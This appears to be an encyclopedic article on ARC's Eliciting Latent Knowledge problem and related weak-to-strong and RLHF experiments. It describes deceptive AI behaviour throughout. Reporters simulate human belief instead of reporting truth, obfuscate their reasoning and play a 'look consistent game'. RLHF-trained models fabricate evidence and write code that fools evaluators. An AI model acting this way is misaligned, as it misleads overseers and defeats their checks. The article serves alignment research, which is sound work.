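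In his main example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that the person wants killings to stay out of the news. Like the human simulator, it has learned what people conclude from the evidence they see, but people care about what actually happened.

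Christiano came to the problem from a different and more ominous failure, in which gradient descent produces a capable agent with goals of its own. This led him to imitative generalisation, as a way to learn what such an agent knows without building it. He then realised that people might acquire the agent's model and still be unable to use it. If the agent cared only about something simple in that model, such as its observations, they might not be able to tell whether its plans were dangerous.

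His first posts on honest question-answering, in 2021, dealt with a machine that learns to predict people's answers. The post on mismatched models added that going through the observations might be the simplest way to translate between two models, even if the machine had no other use for a model of people. He described this as an example that challenged existing methods and didn't claim that human thought works this way.

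Christiano and colleagues give substantial credit for the problem to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where de Blanc wrote his paper when it had an earlier name. They say their own contribution is to describe more precisely the problem, possible approaches to it and why it seems hard. Earlier researchers often wanted a translation that would still work in unfamiliar futures, whereas ARC asks only for correct answers in cases as clear as sensor tampering. ARC studies a predictor trained by gradient descent instead of an agent that revises its goals, but regards this as mostly a difference in framing. ARC is also less confident that the predictor will contain anything resembling a model of the world.

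### Whether mismatch is what stops better labels

The human simulator can fit the labels even without a mismatch. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent share the same variables, and their theorems still allow training to produce the simulator. The evaluator in their framework has the relevant concept but still makes mistakes, either because it misjudges or because the truth is hidden from it. They add that a mismatch could make the problem hard even to define, since it isn't clear what an honest answer would be about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

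Mismatch might still explain why better labels can't solve the problem. Suppose imitative generalisation works and the best net keeps the "diamond" node. The operator then has all the predictor's information and can correctly label the attack on the camera's memory. A reporter might fit these labels by simulating the operator, but a good enough simulation would do no harm, because the operator has that information. If the net has no "diamond" node, the same operator can't label the attack. So mismatch is what defeats the last proposal in ARC's sequence.

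This conclusion depends on all of ARC's assumptions, including honest assistants, a successful search, and an operator who can use an enormous new model. Real developers might face other obstacles first, such as having no way to stage certain kinds of tampering or lacking the resources to teach people some of what the predictor knows. Either could leave the simulator undetected even if the predictor used only human concepts. Mismatch would remain even if developers overcame the other obstacles, which makes it a natural focus for worst-case research.

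### Whether capable models will share human concepts

The worst case may never arise if the concepts people use are also the ones that best predict the world. *The Pointers Problem* gives a reason to expect that they are. Trees are a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree reveals something about others. An alien or an AI with a radically different model could notice this pattern because it helps with prediction. Researchers often call the broader idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. Its supporters also point out that babies learn what a word means from very few examples, which would be hard to explain if they didn't already divide the world into roughly the right categories.

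Some human concepts will fail this test. Wentworth's examples are ghosts and perpetual motion machines, which people can think about although nothing in the world corresponds to them. Diamonds seem much more likely to pass, since their hardness and value help explain what people do with them.

But even if the predictor has a variable for the diamond, someone still has to find it. Christiano and colleagues consider a simple case where a single neuron represents whether the diamond is there. Researchers could search for it by hand, or train a reporter restricted to a few neurons. Either method might instead find a neuron that represents whether a person thinks the diamond is there, which the predictor could use to predict people's behaviour. That neuron's connections to other neurons might reveal the mistake.

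Shared concepts would therefore make ontology identification much easier without solving it. ARC considers the optimistic view plausible but doesn't think anyone knows enough to be confident in it.

### Whether a general solution would know too much

Another objection is that a general solution would be implausibly powerful. Suppose a method takes correct labels for easy cases and produces a reporter that is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and to answer "yes" correctly in at least one case outside the easy set. The trainers could add the new cases to their labels and run the method again, perhaps with different sensors and a new predictor. They could accept a "yes" from any reporter in the series, since none gives a false one. If every round produced a new case for as long as any remained, the process could stop only when the reporters had covered every case.

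The final set of reporters would have to apply human concepts in situations unlike anything in the labels. How people extend a concept to new situations depends partly on what they want to use it for. Suppose surgery turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image. Its organs work perfectly, but it will starve because its reversed molecules are incompatible with all the food on Earth. The owner wouldn't want a reporter to call this dog healthy, but a mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. The labels covered only factual questions, so it's unclear how the reporter could have learned to treat the two differently. The argument's proponents hoped to use this puzzle to prove that no such method exists, but they didn't find a proof.

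One weakness of the argument is that a guarantee of at least one new case doesn't ensure useful progress. Suppose reporters judge whether Hungarian essays are about astrology, and the easy set contains only short, simple essays. A new reporter could remove one blank space from the end of an essay and pass it to the previous reporter. Each round would add essays that were slightly too long for the previous reporter, but no number of rounds would add one that was hard to understand.

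The safety guarantee is also unrealistically strong. If each round independently had a 99.9% chance of adding no false "yes", the chance of no errors would be about 37% over 1,000 rounds and below 1% over 5,000.

Repeated labelling also can't create information. If the original labels, the predictor and the method's assumptions aren't enough to settle a hard case, labels derived from them won't settle it either. Proponents accept this, but reply that nobody knows how much information the original labels contain, so the repeated rounds might be a slow way of extracting it.

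ARC's restriction to clear-cut questions weakens the argument further. A reporter could leave borderline cases unanswered, and the planner could look for plans in which the diamond is unambiguously safe. Proponents reply that recognising a borderline case also requires knowing what people care about. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't think to treat the dog as an exception. This is a serious difficulty for broad words like "healthy", but it matters less for ARC's central question, because people can agree that a stolen diamond is no longer in the room without settling every use of the word "diamond".

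Christiano and colleagues wrote that they were very uncertain whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. The second difficulty they identified was learned optimisation, in which the predictor learns to run searches or train further models as it works. They doubted that one of these problems could safely be studied by assuming the other is solved, because the boundary between them is unclear and researchers could miss important difficulties there.

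## Which reporter training selects when the loss does not decide

When the direct translator and the human simulator fit the labels equally well, inductive bias determines which one training produces. Gradient descent has some bias of its own. Trainers can add more with a regularizer, a penalty that depends on how a reporter computes its answers. Training then minimises

total = average loss on the labels + λ × penalty

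where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With perfect labels, the first term is the same for both reporters, so the one with the smaller penalty has the smaller total, however small λ is. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would always be smaller for the translator. They tried five and found a counterexample to each, although the penalties do narrow the range of situations in which the simulator wins.

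### The size of each reporter

The simulator needs a model of how people think the world works, a way to do inference in it, and a way to extract the footage from the predictor. The size of this human model doesn't depend on how large the predictor is. The translator needs a rule for computing each human concept from the predictor's variables. It doesn't need a model of how the concepts affect one another, because the predictor has already inferred what happened. If the predictor is small, these rules may be short, and the translator may well be the simpler reporter.

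A penalty on complexity would then favour the translator. ARC's pseudocode measures complexity by the sum of the squared weights. Early stopping, which ends training before the loss has stopped falling, might have a similar effect. Trainers could increase the translator's advantage by training a reporter to answer only one question, such as whether there is a diamond in a given place. A translator for that question needs rules for only a few concepts, while a simulator still needs the whole human model. If that reporter were trustworthy, trainers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

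ARC's counterexample is a larger predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room, and the predictor represents the room as solid bodies. If it represented molecules instead, the rule for finding a person would be longer, and it would be longer still for atoms or fields. The human model stays the same size, so at some point the simulator becomes the simpler reporter, even for a single question. ARC concedes that the example isn't realistic and that the rule couldn't grow forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. But ARC thought translation might already be complex for the neural networks of 2021.

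### The Game of Life

ARC makes the comparison precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

The people in ARC's example see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain these counts with a short list of objects. For instance, a type D object has size 5 and moves diagonally, while a type E object has size 13 and moves along rows or columns. When two objects collide, they become an "Active" mass that grows and shrinks at random. At each step, the mass has a 2% chance of emitting a D and a 10% chance of settling into a "Stable" object.

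The predictor models the cells themselves. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that contradict the observed counts, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Let *P(h)* be the resulting probability of a history *h*. When someone asks how likely it is that there is a D at a certain place and time, the reporters compute:

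- direct translator: Σ *P(h)* × [ 1 if the cell pattern for D is there in *h*, otherwise 0 ]
- human simulator: Σ *P(h)* × [ the probability a person would give to a D there after seeing the counts in *h* ]

The translator has to store the cell pattern for each type of object, and the simulator has to store the human theory of how objects behave. ARC assumes that as the objects people recognise consist of more cells, the stored patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells, while the human theory grows more slowly. To illustrate with invented formulas, suppose that for an object of *N* cells, the translator needs *N* bits and the simulator needs 1,000 + 10√*N*.

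| Cells per object | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 1,100 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 11,000 bits |

The simulator becomes the smaller reporter at about 1,370 cells. ARC makes the same argument about running time. The translator has to compare every cell with the stored pattern, but people observe larger objects more coarsely, so the work of human inference grows more slowly than the number of cells.

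This example shows that the simulator can be both smaller and faster, but the result depends on the assumed growth rates. A large, regular object might have a much shorter description than a list of its cells, and the translator could use that description.

### A predictor that already models people

A predictor that forecasts footage of people may already contain a model of human reasoning. A reporter that shares weights with the predictor could reuse that model instead of supplying its own, as the simulator has had to do so far. Christiano assumed this kind of sharing in the earlier figures of 1,000 bits for predicting human answers and 10,000 for honest ones. Christiano and colleagues consider such sharing almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter train together.

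They nevertheless leave weight sharing out of their main argument. Preventing the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people would not stop it from learning its own, which could still be simpler than translation, so a solution has to handle that harder case anyway. Leaving out weight sharing also makes the argument more general, because it then applies to predictors that have no need to model people. For example, a predictor of protein shapes might be so complex that translating its state would take more bits than a new model of a biologist.

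This is a sensible choice for a worst-case argument. Weight sharing matters more when estimating how often training would produce the simulator, because it could make the simulator the simpler reporter long before the predictor becomes enormous.

### Running time and early variables

ARC's second penalty is on computation time. To answer even one question, the simulator has to do inference in the whole human net, while the translator might only have to look up a few values. A large predictor can reverse this advantage too. If it has 10¹³ nodes and most answers depend on many of them, the translator can take longer than the simulator even if it spends little time on each node.

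However, the simulator's running time may not be fixed. As the examples with human operators showed, a simulator may have to do the best inference it can to match the labels, and harder scenes require more inference. The translator can reuse the predictor's inference, and this advantage could increase as the predictor grows.

This can decide the outcome only if the training set contains hard enough problems. An encrypted message would be hard for the simulator to decode, but the predictor probably couldn't decode it either, so the translator would have no advantage. Trainers would need scenes that the predictor has worked out, that the simulator cannot work out again without a lot of computation, and for which no other shortcut saves more time than translation. ARC could not rule out that such a dataset exists, and considered this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones.

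The third penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The predicted footage comes last, so a reporter that depends on it is suspicious. ARC proposes penalizing the reporter for both its own computation and all the predictor's computation needed to produce the values it reads. If the penalty didn't count the reporter's own computation, the reporter could avoid it by reading only the inputs and repeating the predictor's computation itself.

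Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond in the second minute, and the screen rips in the ninth. If the predictor works through events in order, the translator can answer "no" once the predictor reaches the second minute. The simulator has to wait until the ninth, because the rip determines whether a viewer will notice the theft.

The order can also favour a dishonest reporter. Suppose a very competent robber rigs the camera in the first minute so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond later only if nobody can detect the theft. After the first minute, it is clear that no viewer will believe the diamond was stolen, even though it may be. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. The penalty favours this shortcut if it ever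 saves time on the training set.

### Working with only one predictor

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would give nonsense if those nodes meant something else in another predictor. The simulator needs only the nodes for the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. ARC's fourth idea is to penalise a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with, in addition to a penalty on complexity or time.

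The reason for this penalty is that a translation also reveals something about the predictor. Someone who knows the human model, and how its concepts correspond to the predictor's variables, already knows a lot about how the predictor works. Suppose, with invented figures, that the predictor takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, the translator 100,000 and the simulator 20,000. Described separately, the predictor and translator take 1,100,000 bits in total, while the predictor and simulator take 1,020,000. But if the translator makes 90,000 bits of the predictor's description unnecessary, the first total falls to 1,010,000 and the penalty favors the translator.

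A simulator can get around the penalty by storing a description of the predictor it expects. Before each answer, it checks a random part of the actual predictor against that description and gives nonsense if they differ, so it works with only one predictor. The description is long if the predictor is complicated, but some very large predictors have short descriptions. For example, the same few rules govern every cell in the Game of Life, however many cells there are.

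A predictor of the real world would also need to know the world's starting state, including everything it knows about human psychology, and a description of that state can't be short. Christiano and colleagues don't expect this to rescue the proposal. Both reporters fully describe how people answer questions, so both save about the same amount on the human part of the predictor, and savings on the rest of the predictor have to make up the difference. They add that the question isn't completely settled.

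### Inconsistency across inputs

The last penalty compares a reporter's answers on many inputs. ARC's example is a robber who will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Across some set of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time.

Some of the plans have a property X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, that looks harmless but is a step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor has learned this and gives tampering a probability of 49% when X is present. A person can notice X but doesn't understand its significance, so still gives tampering a probability of 1%.

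When X is present, the diamond looks safe in about 50% of the predicted outcomes. A person who sees it looking safe considers two explanations equally likely, namely that the vault stopped the robber and that someone tampered with the sensors. The simulator therefore reports tampering in half of that 50%, and a successful defence in the other half. ARC gives these figures:

| | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
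|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | about 6% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | about 0.5% |

The simulator's answers are strongly anti-correlated, because once one explanation accounts for the footage, a person has no reason to add the other. (If the person treats the two events as independent, the simulator's figure for "both" should be about 0.25%, which makes the anti-correlation slightly stronger.) The translator's answers don't show this pattern. The two events might actually be related, for instance because the vault has the resources for only one of them, but the simulator would still add a negative correlation of its own. Trainers could look for this kind of pattern and penalise it.

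A reporter could respond by playing what ARC calls the "look consistent game". It would start with the simulator's answers, search for pairs of events whose correlation will look suspicious, and adjust its answers in the opposite direction. It might even look more consistent than the translator. To do this, it has to know where human expectations go wrong. That seems to require running the predictor many times, but a model between the human net and the predictor might be enough. In ARC's example, the human net has size *N*, the intermediate model 2*N* and the predictor 10¹² × *N*, so running the intermediate model many times would still take little compute compared with translating the predictor.

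Christiano and colleagues describe this counterexample as far from watertight. They think some way to cheat always exists because consistency alone would otherwise be enough to establish the truth, whereas people usually also need a preference for simple theories that have worked before. That makes cheating plausible, but it doesn't show that cheating would be easier than honesty. Computer science offers some reason for hope, because a verifier can check much harder claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. The two provers have to give consistent answers without knowing what the other was asked. A reporter that has no access to the other inputs the trainers will compare is in a similar position.

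### Proposals from the 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to suggest training methods that survived the counterexamples it had published. According to ARC, it received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. ARC had already considered many of the ideas. The prize-winning proposals overcame the counterexamples known at the time, and ARC then described new counterexamples.

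The simulator always gives the same answers for the same footage, so one group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary even when the footage doesn't. But a dishonest reporter can also vary its answers, by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible given the footage. If a person thinks there is a 10% chance of tampering, this reporter will report tampering about one time in ten, whether or not any took place. It is barely larger or slower than the ordinary simulator.

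Other entrants tried to recognise the simulator by its model of human reasoning. They expected that another network could use the simulator's internal values to predict human behaviour, such as how people answer when they are unsure. The counterexample is an obfuscated simulator, which computes the same answers in a scrambled form that is useless for anything else. Cryptographers widely believe that such strong obfuscation is possible, and ARC thinks much weaker forms would defeat these proposals. Scrambling makes the simulator somewhat larger and slower, but it could still be smaller and faster than a very large translator.

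The most common prize-winning approach rewarded the reporter for answers that help another AI, usually one trying to guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers don't help with that in any simple way. But a reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. To prevent this, entrants restricted the wording and required consistent answers. ARC replied that a reporter could still encode information in details that the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Trainers could exclude irrelevant questions like that one, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage doesn't settle many relevant details either. ARC's objection assumes that a reporter could encode information this way efficiently, which ARC regarded as a substantial extra assumption because it isn't clear that a reporter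 could.

The table gives four other approaches.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise large changes in the answers when the predictor's state changes slightly | If a robber raises a fake screen in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, the simulator's answer suddenly changes once the screen moves too fast for the camera | The predictor may store sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change with a large effect on the truth |
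| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | Compression could discard what the reporter needs to work out people's beliefs | The most compact summary may itself describe what a person would believe |
| Change the predictor's state until the reporter gives a different answer, then check whether its other answers still make sense | A translator's answers should change in a way that fits the new situation | A simulator can treat the change as a coded message that tells it which situation to pretend is real |
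| Let the predictor pass some of its work to a model of human inference | The human model can do useful work only if it receives an accurate description of events | The predictor can describe an imaginary computer and have the human model carry out its calculations |

Some entrants proposed training many reporters and selecting those that agreed with one another. This helps only if the group already contains translators. If training favours certain kinds of simulator, they will be more numerous and will agree with one another. In its own practical approach, ARC would take even a single alarm seriously, and would vary the penalties, network architectures and optimisation algorithms as well as the data. It would try penalties on late variables, and would try combining penalties on size, time and the number of compatible predictors.

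### Grounds for expecting the translator

These counterexamples leave considerable room for ARC's initial hope. Unless translation is long or slow, or the reporter can easily reuse a model of people, reading off what the predictor has already computed may well be simpler than reconstructing a person's conclusions.

The order of training might also help. According to the Alignment Research Center, machine learning researchers often expect a system that is honest early in training to stay honest, because small updates can preserve honesty, while switching to dishonesty would take a larger one. A prize-winning proposal applies this idea by training a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors and penalising the difference between each reporter and the next. The first predictor is simple enough that translation should be the easiest way to answer.

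ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, unrelated way of making predictions. In the Game of Life, it might start by reasoning about gliders and later begin to reason about cells as well. The new method may have little influence at first, but the translator immediately needs a complete set of rules for it. Simulating a human for the new method could be a smaller change than adding those rules. The reporter would then be honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate people for the rest. The approach could still work if capable models develop gradually, or if they translate between their own methods in a way the reporter can reuse.

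Christiano and colleagues also thought that some of their penalties "almost" work. A reporter under enough pressure to answer quickly and consistently may have to use translation internally, even if it mixes in shortcuts that sometimes give false answers. The reporter that stopped early in the rigged camera example did this, since it searched for arguments about the diamond as well as about people's beliefs. ARC hoped to use imitative generalisation to learn the translation and the shortcuts in a form that people could separate, and then to keep only the translation. ARC thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better penalties would make a typical bad reporter use this mix of translation and shortcuts.

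ARC at first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss that favours the translator. By the time it wrote the report, several of its methods seemed to handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and it was no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%, though his co-authors held different views.

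### From reasons for consistency to mechanistic explanations

In 2021, ARC was most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven, and both the translator's and the simulator's answers will usually fit this expectation. The translator's answers may fit because two of the predictor's neurons, one for the diamond's presence at each time, are strongly connected, whereas the simulator's fit because it searches for a story that meets people's expectations. Training could favour reporters whose consistency has a simple explanation, or one that comes from the predictor. If a reporter found a clever way to look consistent, the explanation would have to include that method.

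Christiano and colleagues admitted that they had no good account of what a "reason" is or how to use one. In much of its later work, ARC has tried to develop such an account through heuristic arguments, which estimate how a computation behaves by combining approximations. A typical approximation is to treat two quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. These arguments are less strict than proofs, and ARC hopes they can apply to systems too complex for proofs.

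One intended use is mechanistic anomaly detection. In the SmartVault, people would first find an explanation for why the predicted footage shows a diamond in ordinary clips. That explanation would normally involve a real diamond and a working camera. If a new plan also led to footage of a diamond, but the usual explanation did not account for it, the system would raise an alarm. This might avoid having to translate the predictor's concepts at all. But the cause of an anomaly can also be harmless, such as a new camera, and an ARC researcher replying to criticism of the agenda listed false alarms among his biggest concerns.

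Mechanistic anomaly detection has made little progress. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, lists it as an optional part of the center's plan. According to the account, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it is "mostly on the back burner".

ARC now concentrates on an earlier step, explaining how neural networks behave. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes the shift from ELK to a framework based on the matching sampling principle. This principle is the conjecture that, for any network architecture, there is a method of estimating a network's behaviour from its weights that, averaged over random networks of that architecture, does at least as well as running the network on samples.

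The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates the difference with the share of whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 600 do. Estimating by sampling means assuming that the rest are similar, which gives 60%. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the share should be about half and that the result for one number can't be used to predict the result for another. It is then corrected only for the numbers checked, which gives about 50.00001%. If that turned out to be badly wrong, ARC would expect there to be a further argument explaining why.

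A mechanistic method is appealing for alignment because it never assumes that a model's unobserved behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. Trainers make that assumption when they trust a reporter because it did well on easy cases. ARC currently plans to estimate from a model's weights how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and to train the model to reduce that estimate. An obfuscated algorithm may be impossible to understand after training, so ARC hopes to follow the whole of training and record each new structure as it forms.

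So far, the best results concern random networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a method that estimates the average output of a simple type of network with random weights more efficiently than sampling does, and it has opened a public contest to improve on the method. Trained networks have much more structure, and according to the 2026 account, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding and using such structure.

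David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left "very skeptical" of the agenda and explained why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). One of his objections is that some facts about a network have no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" only because "Obama" follows "Barack" in its training text. If the method accepts such facts as given, it might also accept "the model behaves well whenever anyone checks", a regularity that could hide deception.

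An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from the computation and to take only facts about the training data as given, preferring simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but the statement that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. This answers the objection in principle, but ARC must now explain far more of what a network does.

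Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the plan is to find explanations for how models behave in training, use them to predict how the models will generalise, and build a better loss from those predictions. He thinks such explanations very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is practical at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He still believes that explanations could help define losses in terms of what causes a pattern, but ARC has spent little time on this recently because he expects finding the explanations to be the main difficulty.

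## What experiments on trained models show

ARC compared the two reporters theoretically. Since 2023, researchers have trained models on flawed or limited labels and measured which answers the models learn. A model that gives true answers despite its labellers' mistakes is evidence that training doesn't usually produce the human simulator. But even many such results wouldn't refute ARC's claim, because one plausible case in which training fails is enough to support it.

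### Strong students and weak supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model in place of a human labeller. They trained the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on true labels to see how well it could do. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

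Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here *student* is the larger model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and *ceiling* is its accuracy after training on true labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied all of the supervisor's answers would recover none of it.

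Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. Across 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of it with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size. When predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. That task is less informative about truth, because its "true" labels record people's preferences.

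The students also copied many of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of examples and the student agrees with it on 80%, both must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before one full pass through the dataset. On the language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak required the true labels. Burns and colleagues would expect a student with unlimited data to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. This fits the earlier calculation, in which enough predictable errors outweigh any fixed preference for the truth.

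In a smaller experiment, Burns and colleagues directly tested how the predictability of label errors affects a student. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. It did little better than the supervisor. When the researchers instead used true labels and flipped enough at random to give the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to a supervisor's labels, the student came close to the supervisor's original accuracy, because it averaged out the random errors but kept the predictable ones.

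They also tried errors that follow a simple rule, such as mislabelling the longest examples. Students picked up these errors much faster than they picked up a real small model's errors, although the error rate was the same.

However, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although a more capable model should be better able to predict those mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human labellers. Pretraining would have taught their students little about the mistakes small language models make, whereas a model trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Imitation may therefore have been harder to learn in these experiments than it would be for ARC's reporter.

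The most effective remedy on the language tasks was an extra loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The loss didn't help in every setting, and it assumes that the student's confident predictions are about the right thing. If a model's most natural prediction were what a person would say, the loss could reinforce that prediction.

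### Why students don't simply imitate

Later theoretical work tries to explain why students improve on their supervisors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews studies in which the student improves because it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes, and improves more when the misfit is larger. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), other explanations give the student more capacity, different regularization or early stopping, so the paper begins with linear models that have none of these advantages. In its analysis, the number of examples the supervisor labels matters, and so does the student's width once the student has more features than the supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns that a strong model trained for too long will overfit the weak labels.

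Many of these explanations depend on the student lacking the ability or time to learn the mistakes, so they are less reassuring about a reporter attached to a predictor that already models people well.

The supervisor's error rate is also a poor guide to how good the student will be. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) analyses students that absorb only part of their supervisors' errors. Two supervisors can make equally large errors and still produce students of different quality, because the student can absorb more of one supervisor's errors than the other's. Someone who decides how far to trust each supervisor from raw errors alone can do arbitrarily worse, in relative terms, than someone who also considers which errors the student can absorb.

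Systematic bias is harder to handle than random noise. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors and unlabelled data that both have such biases, and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. Like the confidence loss, this should help if the student's confidence follows the truth more closely than the labels do.

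### Training for human approval

A model trained on people's ratings can go beyond copying their mistakes and learn to produce answers they will wrongly approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this under fairly standard training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to predict people's ratings, then trains a language model to earn high rewards from it.

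The researchers trained language models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the models answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for their answers. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one based on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the second task, the models wrote programs. Pilot evaluators had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. A correct program had to pass all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

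New evaluators then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
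| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

After RLHF, the question-answering models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers. The coding models' programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

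This is good evidence for part of ARC's argument. Training on approval increased approval without making the answers more accurate, and this held for people who had no part in training as well as for the reward. But Wen and colleagues did not establish that the models knew which answers were wrong. The failure ARC describes requires a model that knows its answer is wrong, and a model could instead learn to argue persuasively for whatever answer it happens to choose. The evaluators also had limited time, so the effect may not be the same size with careful labelling.

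*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that fine-tuning a language model to imitate erroneous human answers can make it perform worse than it did before.

### True labels on easy cases

ARC's starting proposal avoids these errors by using only cases that people understand. Burns and colleagues tested this approach, which they call easy-to-hard generalisation, on chess puzzles with difficulty ratings based on how people had fared. They trained models on the best first moves for easy puzzles, in some cases only those rated 800 or below, and tested them on puzzles rated above 2000.

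The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On the hardest puzzles, they did about as well as a model with no such training, or slightly worse. Every label was correct, so the models weren't copying errors. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether they were choosing the moves a weak player would choose, as a human simulator would, or had learned nothing useful about hard positions.

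Results on language tasks were more encouraging. Burns and colleagues defined an example's difficulty by the size of model needed to answer it reliably. Large models trained on easy examples often did well on examples of all difficulties, although harder training examples generally helped. In a preliminary test that used GPT-4's judgements of difficulty, training on the easiest 30% of examples also generalised well, but those judgements were noisy, which may have made the result look better than it was.

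Other researchers leave out human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On one task where the model was much better than people, ICM reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on true labels, while five human annotators reached about 60%.

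The same paper tested ICM on a concept that the model had no reason to consider. The researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM finds concepts that are already prominent in the model, so whether it finds the truth depends on how prominent truth is compared with other concepts.

Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when something else is more prominent than correctness. They gave models with 8 billion parameters pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. In each pair they picked one solution at random and added a distraction, such as a character in the prompt who agreed with it, extra punctuation or a change of tense. They compared several methods of getting the model to identify the correct solution. Some methods used no labels. Another trained a linear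 probe on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given input.

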